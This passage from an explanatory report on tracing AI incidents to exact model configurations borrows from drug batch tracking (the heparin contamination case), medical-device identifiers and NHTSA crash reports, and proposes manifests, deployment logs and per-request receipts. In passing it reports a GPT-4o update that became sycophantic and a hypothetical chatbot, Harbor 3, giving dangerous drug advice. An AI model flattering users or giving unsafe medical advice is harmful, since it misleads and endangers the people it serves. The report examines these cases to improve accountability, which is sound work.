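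If a patient received two batches of a medicine, the report can list two dated entries under that medicine. This layout would suit AI better than the OECD's single optional field for a system's name and version, because a report about a Claude conversation that switched models halfway through would need a dated entry for each model.

Drug companies have the strictest duty to report. In the United States, they have 15 days to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any report of a serious reaction that isn't on the product's label, and they submit other reports periodically (*Adverse events associated with use of immunoglobulin in pediatric patients*). Doctors and patients can also report reactions to the FDA directly. EudraVigilance gets its reports from companies and national regulators (*Comparative Analysis of L-Carnitine and Coenzyme Q10 Adverse Reaction Reports*).

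The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, up from 781,619 in 2011, according to *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026). Since March 2026, the agency has offered a public dashboard with near-real-time access to these reports (Lakhan, 2026, *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*).

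### Why the brand name is not enough

Batches matter most for biological medicines such as insulin and antibodies, which manufacturers produce in or extract from living sources. Production takes many steps, any of which can alter the result, and companies keep revising the process. Several companies may also sell versions under one generic name, including biosimilars, which regulators approve as highly similar to an existing product.

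*Biosimilars 101* describes a rise in Europe, between 1998 and 2004, in cases of a condition in which antibodies stop the body from making red blood cells. Investigators eventually linked the rise to a manufacturing change in Eprex, a drug meant to stimulate red blood cell production. Although only three drugs of that type were on the market, identifying the one responsible was slow and difficult. Eprex had kept its name when its maker changed the product, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

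EU rules now require the brand name and batch number in reports about biological medicines (*Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product*). Vermeer and colleagues checked 49,003 European reports from January 2011 to June 2016, covering ten groups of these medicines. The reports identified the product for 96.7% of the suspected medicines but gave a batch number for only 20.5%. In the US database, reports from 2004 to 2010 gave batch numbers for 24.0% of suspected biological medicines and 7.4% of conventional drugs.

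The EU's 2012 legal provision on traceability had no obvious effect in the years that followed. Batch numbers were present for 29.3% of the suspected medicines in 2011, 11.4% in 2012 and 23.5% in the first half of 2016. The share varied much more between medicines. It was 1.8% for follitropin alfa, a fertility hormone that patients often inject at home, and 69.3% for immunoglobulins, antibodies from donated blood that patients often receive in a hospital. Good records are evidently possible where staff are used to keeping them.

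Vermeer and colleagues give three main reasons for the gaps. Pharmacies and clinics often don't record the batch number, the person writing the report may not have access to the record, and many reporters don't know they should include the number. *Biosimilars in Oncology* adds that the barcodes on some biological products leave out the batch number, although it is printed on the package, so somebody has to copy it by hand.

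In the figures for 2004 to 2010, consumers were more likely than professionals, or any other group, to give a batch number for a biological medicine. They did so 36.3% of the time in the US and 40.7% in Europe, probably because they have the box at home. Harbor's users have nothing equivalent, so they could pass on an identifier only if the company displayed one.

### Contaminated heparin, 2007–2008

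Heparin is a blood thinner extracted mainly from pig intestines. It keeps blood from clotting in the tubes during dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood of people with kidney failure. On January 4, 2008, two children at St. Louis Children's Hospital had severe allergic reactions during dialysis. Their eyes, lips and tongues swelled and their blood pressure dropped. The hospital's records showed two similar incidents in November, according to Washington University Outlook's *Drama in the Dialysis Unit*.

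The doctor leading the inquiry first suspected a chemical reaction in the dialysis equipment. Her team looked up the medicines' lot numbers, the type of tubing and the water sources. But the children couldn't go long without dialysis, so the staff changed all of these at once, switched to another company's heparin and moved the clinic to a different part of the building. This was the safest choice for the children, but if the reactions stopped, the team would not know which change had worked.

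The hospital had too few patients to find the cause by itself. The US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), asked kidney specialists across the country for similar cases, according to its report *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008). Two days after the CDC first heard from Missouri, a dialysis supply company told it of about 50 reactions in six states. A second supplier had been receiving reports of reactions since December 10. As in the attack on Hugging Face, several organizations had each held part of the evidence for weeks.

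The CDC wrote a case definition so that everyone counted the same thing. A confirmed case required hives or swelling beneath the skin, and a probable case required at least two other listed symptoms, such as shortness of breath and nausea. By January 30 the agency had 65 confirmed or probable cases. The dialysis machines' filters came from four companies, and the most common make was used in only 40% of the cases. But in 94% of the cases, the patient had received heparin made by Baxter. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), an audit for Congress, puts Baxter's share of US heparin at about half, so 94% was far more than its market share alone would explain.

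Patients at the same facility share water, machines and staff as well as heparin, so the investigators compared facilities that had reactions with facilities that did not. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (2008) reports that all 21 facilities with reactions used Baxter's heparin, compared with one of the 23 without.

Baxter had recalled nine lots on January 17, based on the reports it had received. One plant had made all nine, eight of them between September and November 2007. The recall was slow to reach clinics, and on January 21 another patient reacted to heparin from a recalled lot. Baxter soon wanted to withdraw nearly all its heparin. The FDA had it wait until February 29, when the agency was satisfied that the other main supplier could prevent a shortage.

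Linking each reaction to a lot was harder because clinics didn't routinely record which lot they had given. In its *heparin healthcare update*, the FDA asked clinicians to include the manufacturer and lot number in their reports "if available".

| What the investigators knew | Reactions | Contaminated heparin present |
|---|---|---|
| That a reaction had occurred | 152 | Not known for all |
| Which lots the clinic had | 130 | 128 (98.5%) |
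| Which lot the patient had received | 54 | 52 (96.3%) |

The 130 reactions are weaker evidence than the 54, because a clinic that stocked a contaminated lot might have given the patient a dose from a clean lot. Investigators of Claude's 2025 routing error would have the same problem if they knew only when a bad answer was given, since most requests still went to the right servers.

### The chemical evidence

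Contaminated heparin had passed the standard quality test, which measured how well a sample slowed clotting. The contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, is a cheaper substance made from animal cartilage that also slows clotting. Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016), in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*, think someone probably added it for profit. The test did not look for the contaminant, much as none of OpenAI's checks on the April 2025 update of GPT-4o measured sycophancy.

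Investigators had to analyze the heparin's composition to find the contaminant. Nuclear magnetic resonance measures signals from the hydrogen atoms of a sample in a strong magnetic field, and these signals depend on which molecules the atoms belong to. The contaminant produces a distinctive signal, which a well-calibrated instrument can detect when the contaminant makes up as little as 0.25% of the sample by weight. The FDA could tell good heparin from bad by late February and identified the contaminant on March 17. When researchers tested unopened vials from nine lots that were under suspicion because of reported reactions, they detected the contaminant in only seven of the lots.

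A contaminant can be present in a harmful batch without causing the harm. In *Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events* (2008), researchers screened suspect and control lots without knowing which were which. The contaminant in the suspect lots set off a chain of reactions in human blood plasma that can produce bradykinin, a substance that lowers blood pressure. Contaminated heparin also lowered blood pressure in pigs. The researchers then made the contaminant themselves and found that it had the same effects, so it is unlikely that some other feature of the bad lots was responsible.

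Even so, some questions remained unanswered. *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014) reports that millions of Americans probably received contaminated heparin, but only a small fraction are known to have reacted. At least ten countries found the contaminant, but only the United States and Germany saw a rise in reported reactions. Tests by Baxter's ingredient supplier traced the contamination of its heparin back to 2006, long before anyone noticed a problem.

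The FDA also couldn't determine whether any particular death in its database was due to contaminated heparin, because the reports were incomplete and the patients were already ill. The lot numbers led back to Baxter's plant and its supplier, but the FDA didn't find the workshop or dealer where the adulteration began. GAO explains that Chinese middlemen combine heparin from many small workshops into a single lot, and that two of these middlemen refused the FDA full access.

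### Finding a pattern in thousands of reports

Doctors noticed the heparin reactions because they were dramatic and came within minutes of treatment. A drug that causes more headaches than expected is much harder to spot, so regulators also search their databases for unusual combinations of drug and reaction.

The natural measure would be a rate, but a database of reports doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. The proportional reporting ratio gets around this by comparing shares of reports. In an invented database of 10,000 reports, the counts are:

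| | This reaction | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | $a = 20$ | $b = 180$ |
| All other drugs | $c = 100$ | $d = 9{,}700$ |

The reaction accounts for 10% of the reports about this drug and about 1% of the reports about other drugs:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/200}{100/9{,}800} \approx 9.8$$

If the drug were typical, about two of its 200 reports would concern this reaction, but 20 do. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 6.2 to 15.5, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess. A common screening rule flags a drug-reaction pair for closer review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the result passes a simple statistical test.

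The number of users drops out of the calculation. Suppose $N$ people take the drug, a fraction $r$ have this reaction, a fraction $s$ have some other one, and a fraction $q$ of all reactions lead to a report. Then $a = Nqr$ and $b = Nqs$, so

$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{Nqr}{Nqr + Nqs} = \frac{r}{r+s}$$

Under-reporting also cancels out of the ratio if it affects all reactions to the drug equally. If only a tenth of the reports had arrived, the ratio would still be 9.8, though based on two cases. But people are usually more likely to report some reactions than others. The next table changes one count at a time, while the drugs themselves stay the same.

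| What happens | Changed count | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.8 |
| News coverage triples reports of this reaction to this drug | $a = 60$ | 24.5 |
| Doctors consider the reaction well known and skip three reports in four | $a = 5$ | 2.6 |
| A scandal over another drug brings 900 more reports of the same reaction | $c = 1{,}000$ | 1.1 |

In the last row, publicity about a different product has made a real signal disappear. Coverage of the Raine lawsuit could have the same effect in a database of AI incidents, because a wave of reports about ChatGPT and suicide would make the same problem in a less famous chatbot look ordinary.

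The ratio also rises when a product gets safer in other ways. If Harbor's company fixed half of the chatbot's other faults, $b$ would fall to 90 and the ratio would rise to 17.8, even though the drug advice had not changed.

Even without these distortions, a ratio would not show that a drug caused the harm, because people who take a drug differ from those who don't. Patients on heart medicines have more heart attacks than average, mainly because they have heart disease. Similarly, the model that OpenAI's router sends distressed users to could account for a large share of self-harm reports even if it handled those conversations better than any other model.

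Despite these weaknesses, the method is appealing for AI because companies rarely publish how much each model is used. But it works only if the reports identify the exact checkpoint. Suppose the 200 reports in the example concern Harbor's new checkpoint, and the reaction is dangerous drug advice. Another 1,800 reports concern Harbor's older checkpoints, and 18 of those reports are about dangerous drug advice. If every report just names "Harbor 3", the analyst has to compare 38 in 2,000 with 82 in 8,000. The ratio drops from 9.8 to 1.9, and the new checkpoint no longer meets the screening rule.

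### Judging a single case

Once a pattern looks suspicious, assessors go back to the individual reports. Many use the Naranjo scale, which assigns points to the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more means that the drug was definitely the cause, 5 to 8 that it probably was, 1 to 4 that it possibly was, and 0 or less that a link is doubtful (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). Four of the questions matter most, and each has a rough counterpart for AI.

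| Question about a medicine | Points | Question about a configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction come after the drug? | Yes +2, no −1 | Was it running when the user got the answer? |
| Did the patient improve after stopping? | Yes +1 | Did such answers become rarer after a rollback? |
| Did the reaction return on re-exposure? | Yes +2, no −1 | Does replaying the input produce the answer again? |
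| Could something else have caused it? | Yes −1, no +2 | Could a tool, a stored memory or another model explain it? |

In the Harbor case, the man's bleeding began after he took ibuprofen (2 points) and, we assume, ended when he stopped taking it (1). Bleeding is a known effect of ibuprofen (1), and the hospital confirmed the bleeding objectively (1). But his blood thinner could have caused bleeding by itself (−1). The total is 4, or "possible". If his doctors could rule out the blood thinner as the sole cause, the score would rise to 7, or "probable". It could reach 9 only if he were deliberately given ibuprofen again, which no responsible doctor would do.

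Real reports seldom contain enough information for such an exercise. Heckmann and colleagues had four assessors score 723 US reports. The assessors gave zero points for timing in 99% of cases because the treatment dates were missing. GPT-5.2, scoring the same reports, often gave the full 2 points because it inferred plausible timing from context. A language model used to fill in missing model versions in an incident database could make the same kind of mistake. Lopez and colleagues added an instruction for one part of their system to score zero when the start of treatment and the start of the reaction were both undated.

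The man's score concerns only whether ibuprofen caused the bleeding. Blaming Harbor also requires showing that its configuration produced the bad advice and that the advice persuaded him to take the pills. Replaying his question can help establish the first but not the second.

Rolling back a model is like stopping a drug for every patient on the same day. It can be much quicker than a recall. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about 24 hours, while Baxter's wider recall had to wait for another company's supply. But the evidence from a rollback can be as hard to interpret as the evidence in St. Louis was. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began the rollback, so any drop in complaints that week could have come from either change.

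AI investigators can replay an incident more easily than drug investigators can. Giving a patient the drug again is dangerous, and the patient's condition has changed since the first dose. An investigator with the preserved configuration can send it the man's conversation a thousand times without hurting anyone, then change one element and repeat the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

Rare failures still take more testing to trace to a configuration. Suppose the suspect configuration gives the dangerous answer three times in 1,000 tries and its predecessor never does in the same number. If both were equally prone to the fault, all three failures would still come from the suspect one time in eight by chance.

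### Where a batch and a configuration differ

A manufacturer fixes the contents of a batch before selling it. Every vial from a contaminated heparin lot came from the same production run, so one lot number could identify them all. A chatbot's configuration, by contrast, can change between two messages. Claude's classifiers can pass a conversation to another model partway through, and Claude Code used to discard the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's pause. One identifier per conversation, the closest equivalent to a batch number on a patient's chart, would not record either change.

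Recording the identifier should be far easier for AI than for medicines, because a server can attach it to every response automatically, whereas a nurse has to find the lot number and copy it. The 20.5% that Vermeer and colleagues found is therefore a poor forecast of how often AI companies could record the identifier in their own logs. It may better indicate how often the identifier would reach an outside database, since that depends on users and journalists knowing that it matters.

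The heparin investigators also had unopened vials, which a log can't fully replace. A vial preserved everything in the product, including a contaminant that nobody had thought to test for, and chemists could re-examine it with better instruments weeks later. Investigators studying a chatbot's answer have only the details that someone decided in advance to log, unless the company has saved the whole configuration in working order. Anthropic's top-k bug in 2025, for example, depended partly on how many requests a server was processing together, which few people would have thought to record for each answer.

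## Medical devices and automated vehicles: software versions in safety reports

A medical device or a car can receive new software years after someone buys it. US law requires companies to report certain injuries and crashes involving these products, including products that contain AI. The FDA collects the device reports, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects the vehicle reports.

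The Harbor 3 case might not reach either agency. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that AI counts as a medical device only if its intended use is the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. A general chatbot sold without medical claims would probably fall outside that definition. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the rules for automated vehicles don't generally apply to general-purpose AI either. But both agencies have had to decide how a report should identify software that keeps changing.

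### How a device is identified

Most medical devices sold in the US carry a unique device identifier (UDI), which has two parts. The device identifier is a code for the company and the model. The production identifier gives details of the particular item, such as its serial number, batch number or expiry date.

Downloaded software has no packaging to carry a batch number, so FDA rules require its production identifier to include the version number. Stand-alone software must also display its unique device identifier (UDI) as readable text, at startup or through a menu command such as "About". Suppose a hospital uses a fictional program, StrokeScan, to look for signs of stroke in brain scans. When the maker replaces version 4.1 with 4.2, the production identifier changes, and a radiologist can copy the new one from the screen.

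The UDI is less helpful when the software is part of a larger machine. A scanner's production identifier may contain only a serial number, and finding the software version then requires the manufacturer's service records. The FDA's public device catalog lists device identifiers but not production identifiers, so it can't serve as a version history. The UDI also doesn't record settings. If two hospitals run StrokeScan 4.2 with different alarm thresholds, the UDI is the same at both.

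### Reports on AI-enabled devices

The FDA publishes reports of device problems in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred, so MAUDE includes some near misses. The report form has fields for the brand name, the unique device identifier (UDI), and the model, catalog, lot and serial numbers. It has no separate field for the software version, so a reporter has to give the version as part of the UDI or mention it in the narrative.

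Researchers often work with less information than that. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* retrieved MAUDE reports by manufacturer and device name. Those names are enough to collect the reports on StrokeScan, but not to compare version 4.1 with 4.2.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a system that identifies microbes in patient samples and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. The study also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but that doesn't match its breakdown, in which the four most-reported types of device account for 82%. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports. They may not be the most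 dangerous ones, since their makers might have more customers or report more diligently.

The researchers measured how often four fields were missing:

| Field | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

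The 73% may be too high, because the study's own counts for that field come to 65%. The gap between the columns may also have little to do with AI. Many of the reports concern a glucose meter that people use at home, and its maker described customers who refused to troubleshoot or never replied to follow-up questions.

None of these fields identifies the software, but the missing dates still matter for tracing. Even with an accurate release history, StrokeScan's maker would need a date to look up which version a hospital was running.

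A completed field can also be wrong. Two reports, both about the glucose meter, list a death as the outcome. In one, the company later learned that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other, the caller did not indicate that the meter was involved. Another report classifies a missed heart problem as an injury, although the company traced the mistake to an analyst rather than its software.

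### Faults that no single report can show

Each device report describes one event, and many machine learning faults can't be detected from a single event. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This can't be identified as a malfunction from that case alone, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy.

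The fault can be seen only across a group of patients. Suppose the software gives ten patients the same estimate and only three are ill. If the estimates were accurate, the chance of three or fewer being ill would be less than one in a thousand. But if ten doctors each saw one of these patients, none would have a reason to file a report, and MAUDE would have no record of the fault.

The researchers describe two ways in which a device can perform worse while its software stays the same. In covariate shift, the patients change, such as when a hospital uses a program on older men that was developed on younger ones. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes. Neither counts as an adverse event. A version number wouldn't reveal either problem, though it would help an investigator rule out an update as the cause.

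Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter if they have significantly updated the training data or substantially changed the conditions of use. That would give regulators a rough history of changes, but they couldn't tell whether a particular injury happened before or after an update unless each change also had an exact date. Hospitals can't always supply that date, because they may not know when a vendor updates a language model's weights, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*.

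The main objection to broader surveillance is the cost of monitoring. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) warns that hospitals won't widely adopt monitoring that is too expensive or burdensome. It recommends concentrating on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could harm patients, and relying on existing safety processes for the rest. This is a reasonable argument against continuously checking every device's accuracy, but a much weaker one against recording a version number, which software can do automatically.

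### Updates authorized in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorized device normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed manufacturers to describe intended changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

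In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. StrokeScan's plan might allow its maker to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner, provided that each new version detects at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The maker could release a version that met this threshold to hospitals without a new submission, but a version that also looked for tumors would need one.

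One authorization can therefore cover a series of models, much as an alias can. An outsider who reads the authorized plan learns which changes the company may make, but not which ones it has made or when.

The law lets the FDA require suitable labeling and a notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The agency's nonbinding guidance recommends updating the labeling after each change and mentions a version history as one way to inform users. Under the FDA's quality rules, companies must also keep records of design changes, which the agency's inspectors can examine. So a detailed history should exist for every such device, but a patient or researcher may not be able to read it.

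### Version fields in crash reports

NHTSA requires crash reports under a standing general order first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). In that notice, the agency decided to keep the order in its current form for now, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

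The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and the crash had any of these results:

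- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing (automated driving systems only)

Companies report many of the less serious crashes involving automated driving systems once a month. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year in total. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

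The form has always included the version, but NHTSA has changed what it means:

| In effect | Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|---|
| From 2021 | One, for the version | Hardware and software version numbers |
| From May 2023 | Three, for the system, hardware and software | A version number in each |
| From June 2025 | One, for the "automation feature version" | A trade name or other designator |

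The 2023 form was the best of the three for tracing incidents to software versions. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* (2025) explains that each version field had one flag for "unknown" and another for a claim of confidentiality, so a reader could tell whether the company lacked the information or withheld it. The current form is much vaguer, and its wording arguably allows a company to enter only a product name such as Ford's BlueCruise, which is about as informative as "Harbor 3". California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), which refers users to NHTSA's definitions, has one column for the version and one for the confidentiality claim, but none for "unknown".

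The version is also not on the list of fields that trigger an updated report. Under the order, a company that learns a month later that it gave the wrong version "should" contact NHTSA about the error, but it must file an update if it learns that an air bag deployed.

### Exists, filled in, readable

A field on a form is useful to the public only if the company fills it in and NHTSA can publish the answer.

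Companies fail to report some crashes on time because they don't know about them. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set them up to send crash information. It learned of one death two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when investigators called. A company with better data links can therefore appear to have more crashes than a competitor because it hears about more of them.

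Other reports contain a version that outsiders can't see. Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its system was designed for. To claim it for the version, a company ticks a box and sends a supporting request. A redaction notice replaces the answer in the public copy. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel decides on the claim, so a redaction doesn't show that NHTSA has accepted it.

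NHTSA wrote in a 2022 summary of its early data that multiple companies had claimed confidentiality for these fields. Because each company decides whether to make that claim, the visible versions are not a random sample. If one large operator hid every version and several small ones hid none, researchers would see versions only for the small fleets, which account for a minority of the traffic.

Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that it must follow federal law and had already limited which fields companies could claim as confidential. The agency can still read the withheld software versions, so it can group crashes by release even when outsiders cannot.

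NHTSA already withholds the last six characters of each vehicle identification number to protect privacy, but adds its own code that stays the same whenever that vehicle appears. It could replace each confidential software version with a code in the same way. Researchers could then see, for example, that one unnamed version was in 12 crashes and another in three, as long as the company had entered its versions consistently.

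They would still need exposure data, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that driving conditions matter as well as mileage. Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but the agency declined. It sees the order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates.

### A recall defined by a software release

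In May 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The recall covered Waymo's fifth-generation driving system with software released before November 7, 2024. Waymo had finished updating its fleet by the end of December 2024, so the recall identified the vehicles by software they no longer ran.

In this case, the software version defined the affected fleet. The vehicle's model would have been too broad, because the same car was affected in October and repaired by January. Waymo could sort its vehicles precisely only because it knew which software each one had and when it had received the update.

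The public crash data are less precise. NHTSA publishes the month and year of each crash but not the day, and Waymo's cars got the new software over several weeks. If a car hit a gate in November 2024, the date alone doesn't show whether it had the old software or the new. The crash form still had a separate software field at that time, so a reader could tell from the report, provided Waymo had filled in the field and left it public. For a crash today, the company might enter only the name of the driving system, and the report would not show whether the car's software was from before or after a cutoff.

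## What a deployment record must contain

A chatbot company needs a software history like the one Waymo used for its recall. Because a chatbot's configuration can change mid-conversation, the company also has to record the configuration used for each request, and incident reports have to refer to those records.

Four linked tables can hold all of this:

- the manifest, which lists the parts of each configuration
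- the deployment log, which shows when each configuration ran and how much use it received
- the receipts, one for each request
- the incident entries, which cite the receipts of the answers involved

A configuration identifier links the manifest, the log and the receipts, and a receipt number links the receipts to the incidents. An investigator can then trace an injury back to a system prompt, or start from a faulty prompt and find every reported incident that involved it.

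Most of the fields come from published proposals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a dated, tamper-evident list of changes and decisions across a model's lifecycle. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt" for each answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends a "run record" that lets other people rerun a test under the same conditions. Ezell and colleagues and Sidhu and colleagues cover the incident itself. The four-table layout combines these proposals, and "Added" marks a field that none of them includes in that form.

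### The manifest

Suppose Harbor's company is testing a shorter system prompt. Configuration A has the old prompt, configuration B has the new one, and everything else is the same. B's manifest might contain:

| Part | Example | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration identifier | B-d208 | Added |
| Weights | Digest 9e02… | *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Ojewale and colleagues |
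| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Digest 41fa… | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| System prompt | Digest b7d1… | *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Ojewale and colleagues |
| Tools | Drug-interaction table, version 2.3 | Ojewale and colleagues, Ezell and colleagues |
| Filters | Medical-advice classifier, version 14 | Ojewale and colleagues |
| Sampling defaults | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort | Ojewale and colleagues, Schmalbach |
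| Scaffolding | Build 5.2.0 | Ezell and colleagues |
| Serving build and precision | Build 881, 8-bit | *Inference for Reasoning Models*, as serving configuration |

A digest is a hash of a file's contents, like Replicate's version labels. The software creates the configuration identifier by hashing each part, listing the digests in a fixed order and hashing the list. Changing one word of the prompt changes the prompt's digest and therefore the identifier. Two groups of servers with identical parts get the same identifier without coordination. If one group is still running last week's build, its identifier will differ even if the engineers believe they updated it.

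The software that answers requests should compute the digests from what it has loaded. A manifest computed from xAI's public repository in July 2025 would have missed at least one of the lines the company's code had added to Grok's instructions.

The manifest should contain only what stays fixed until someone changes it. If it included values that change with every request, such as the user's name in a prompt template or the number of requests in a batch, almost every request would create a new configuration. For a prompt template, the digest of the unfilled template belongs in the manifest, and the digest of the completed text belongs in the receipt.

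A company can publish a digest of its model's weights without revealing them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI services that depends on this. The provider publishes a digest of its model in advance, so it can't later claim to have promised a different one, and auditors check randomly chosen answers. A digest of a short entry, such as the temperature, is less safe because anyone could compute the digest of every plausible value and see which one matches. The company should therefore add a secret random string to each short entry before computing its digest.

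A manifest identifies a configuration but does not guarantee that a rerun will give the same text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* lists other things an exact replay may require, including the state of the random number generator, the history of the cache and a trace of each batch. The company also has to keep the files themselves, because nobody can rebuild a deleted file from its digest.

### The deployment log

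The company runs the test for a week, assigning conversations to the two prompts at random, and then goes back to A for everyone.

| From (UTC) | To (UTC) | Configuration | Where | Share | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 5, 09:00 | October 12, 09:00 | A | Website and app | 90% | 9 million |
| October 5, 09:00 | October 12, 09:00 | B | Website and app | 10% | 1 million |
| October 12, 09:00 | Still running | A | Website and app | 100% | Not yet final |

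The fields for the times, places and changes of a rollout come from Ojewale and colleagues, whose list of events includes "RolloutChanged" and "ServingConfigChanged". They want a reviewer to be able to tell from the audit trail whether a disputed answer came from a limited pilot, a partial rollout or a full one, and to see the scale of use. The exact count of uses for each configuration, which is needed to calculate rates, is an addition to their fields.

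Most rollouts are less tidy than this one. Anthropic's fix for the 2025 routing error took nearly two weeks to reach all of its own platforms, so a single date would have been wrong for some of the traffic. The log needs a new row whenever the share of traffic changes noticeably. The company can calculate the shares by counting receipts, which record what ran rather than what the engineers planned.

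The company also has to decide what to count. If a conversation switches configurations halfway through, the company could count it once for each configuration, or it could count messages instead. The choice can change the result, as the comparison of A and B will show.

Anyone who relies on the log also needs to know that nobody has rewritten it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a hash chain, where each entry includes a digest of the previous one. If someone edits entry 40, its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute entry 41 and every later one. Someone who controls the whole file can do that, so the researchers also suggest anchoring the chain to an outside timestamping service. If the company sends the latest digest to an outsider every evening, it can't later change entries the digest covers undetected.

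A hash chain shows only that an entry is unchanged, so a mistake made when the entry was written stays in the log. Outside monitoring can catch some of these mistakes. Leshin and colleagues built a system that keeps its own log of when an API's behavior was stable and when it changed. If that log shows a change on a day when the company's log has no entry, someone should investigate why.

### Receipts

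The man in the Harbor case asked about ibuprofen during the test week. This is the receipt for the answer:

| Field | Example | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number | R-58213907 | Schmalbach |
| Conversation | C-7730412 | Ezell and colleagues |
| Time | October 7, 2026, 16:20:41 UTC | Schmalbach |
| Name the user saw | Harbor 3 | Schmalbach |
| Configuration that answered | B-d208 | Added |
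| Experiment arm | Short-prompt test, new prompt | Added |
| Fallback to another model | None | Schmalbach |
| Filters | No intervention | Schmalbach |
| Tools | Drug-interaction table: timed out | Schmalbach, Ezell and colleagues |
| Digests of the full input and the answer | 0c6e…, f19b… | Ojewale and colleagues |
| Withheld | Contents of memory, for privacy | Schmalbach |

The daughter's screenshot couldn't have shown that her father was in a test group, or that the chatbot had failed to reach its table of drug interactions.

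The entries "None" and "No intervention" are useful because an empty field could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody logged it. For the same reason, Schmalbach requires the list of withheld details. But the proposal makes the name of the model that actually answered optional, although an investigator will almost certainly need it.

Schmalbach illustrates the idea with Northstar, a fictional company whose software summarizes contracts. One summary leaves out an exception in the contract. The receipt shows that the alias contract-pro-latest pointed to a version from April 18, while Northstar had tested the one from March 2. It also shows that the system used no fallback and did not shorten the input, and it lists the six passages that the search tool retrieved. The team can rule out several causes and rerun the request on the older version with the same passages.

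However, Northstar's receipt has no field for the system prompt. If a colleague had edited the prompt that week, the team could easily have blamed the new model for the colleague's mistake. An identifier for the whole configuration would have prevented this, because it changes whenever the prompt does.

No major service seems to offer complete receipts yet. Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems on April 29, 2026. Each documented parts of a receipt, but none documented a portable record of the full route. OpenAI and Anthropic return the service tier (such as priority or standard) that handled a request, and OpenRouter returns the name of the model that answered after a fallback. The survey covers only documentation, so some of the companies may keep better records internally.

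Few users will want to read all this, and they don't need to. According to Ezell and colleagues, people who send OpenAI feedback can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the logs. Harbor's company could print a short code under each answer and on every exported chat, like the batch number on a box of medicine. The code would then appear in most screenshots.

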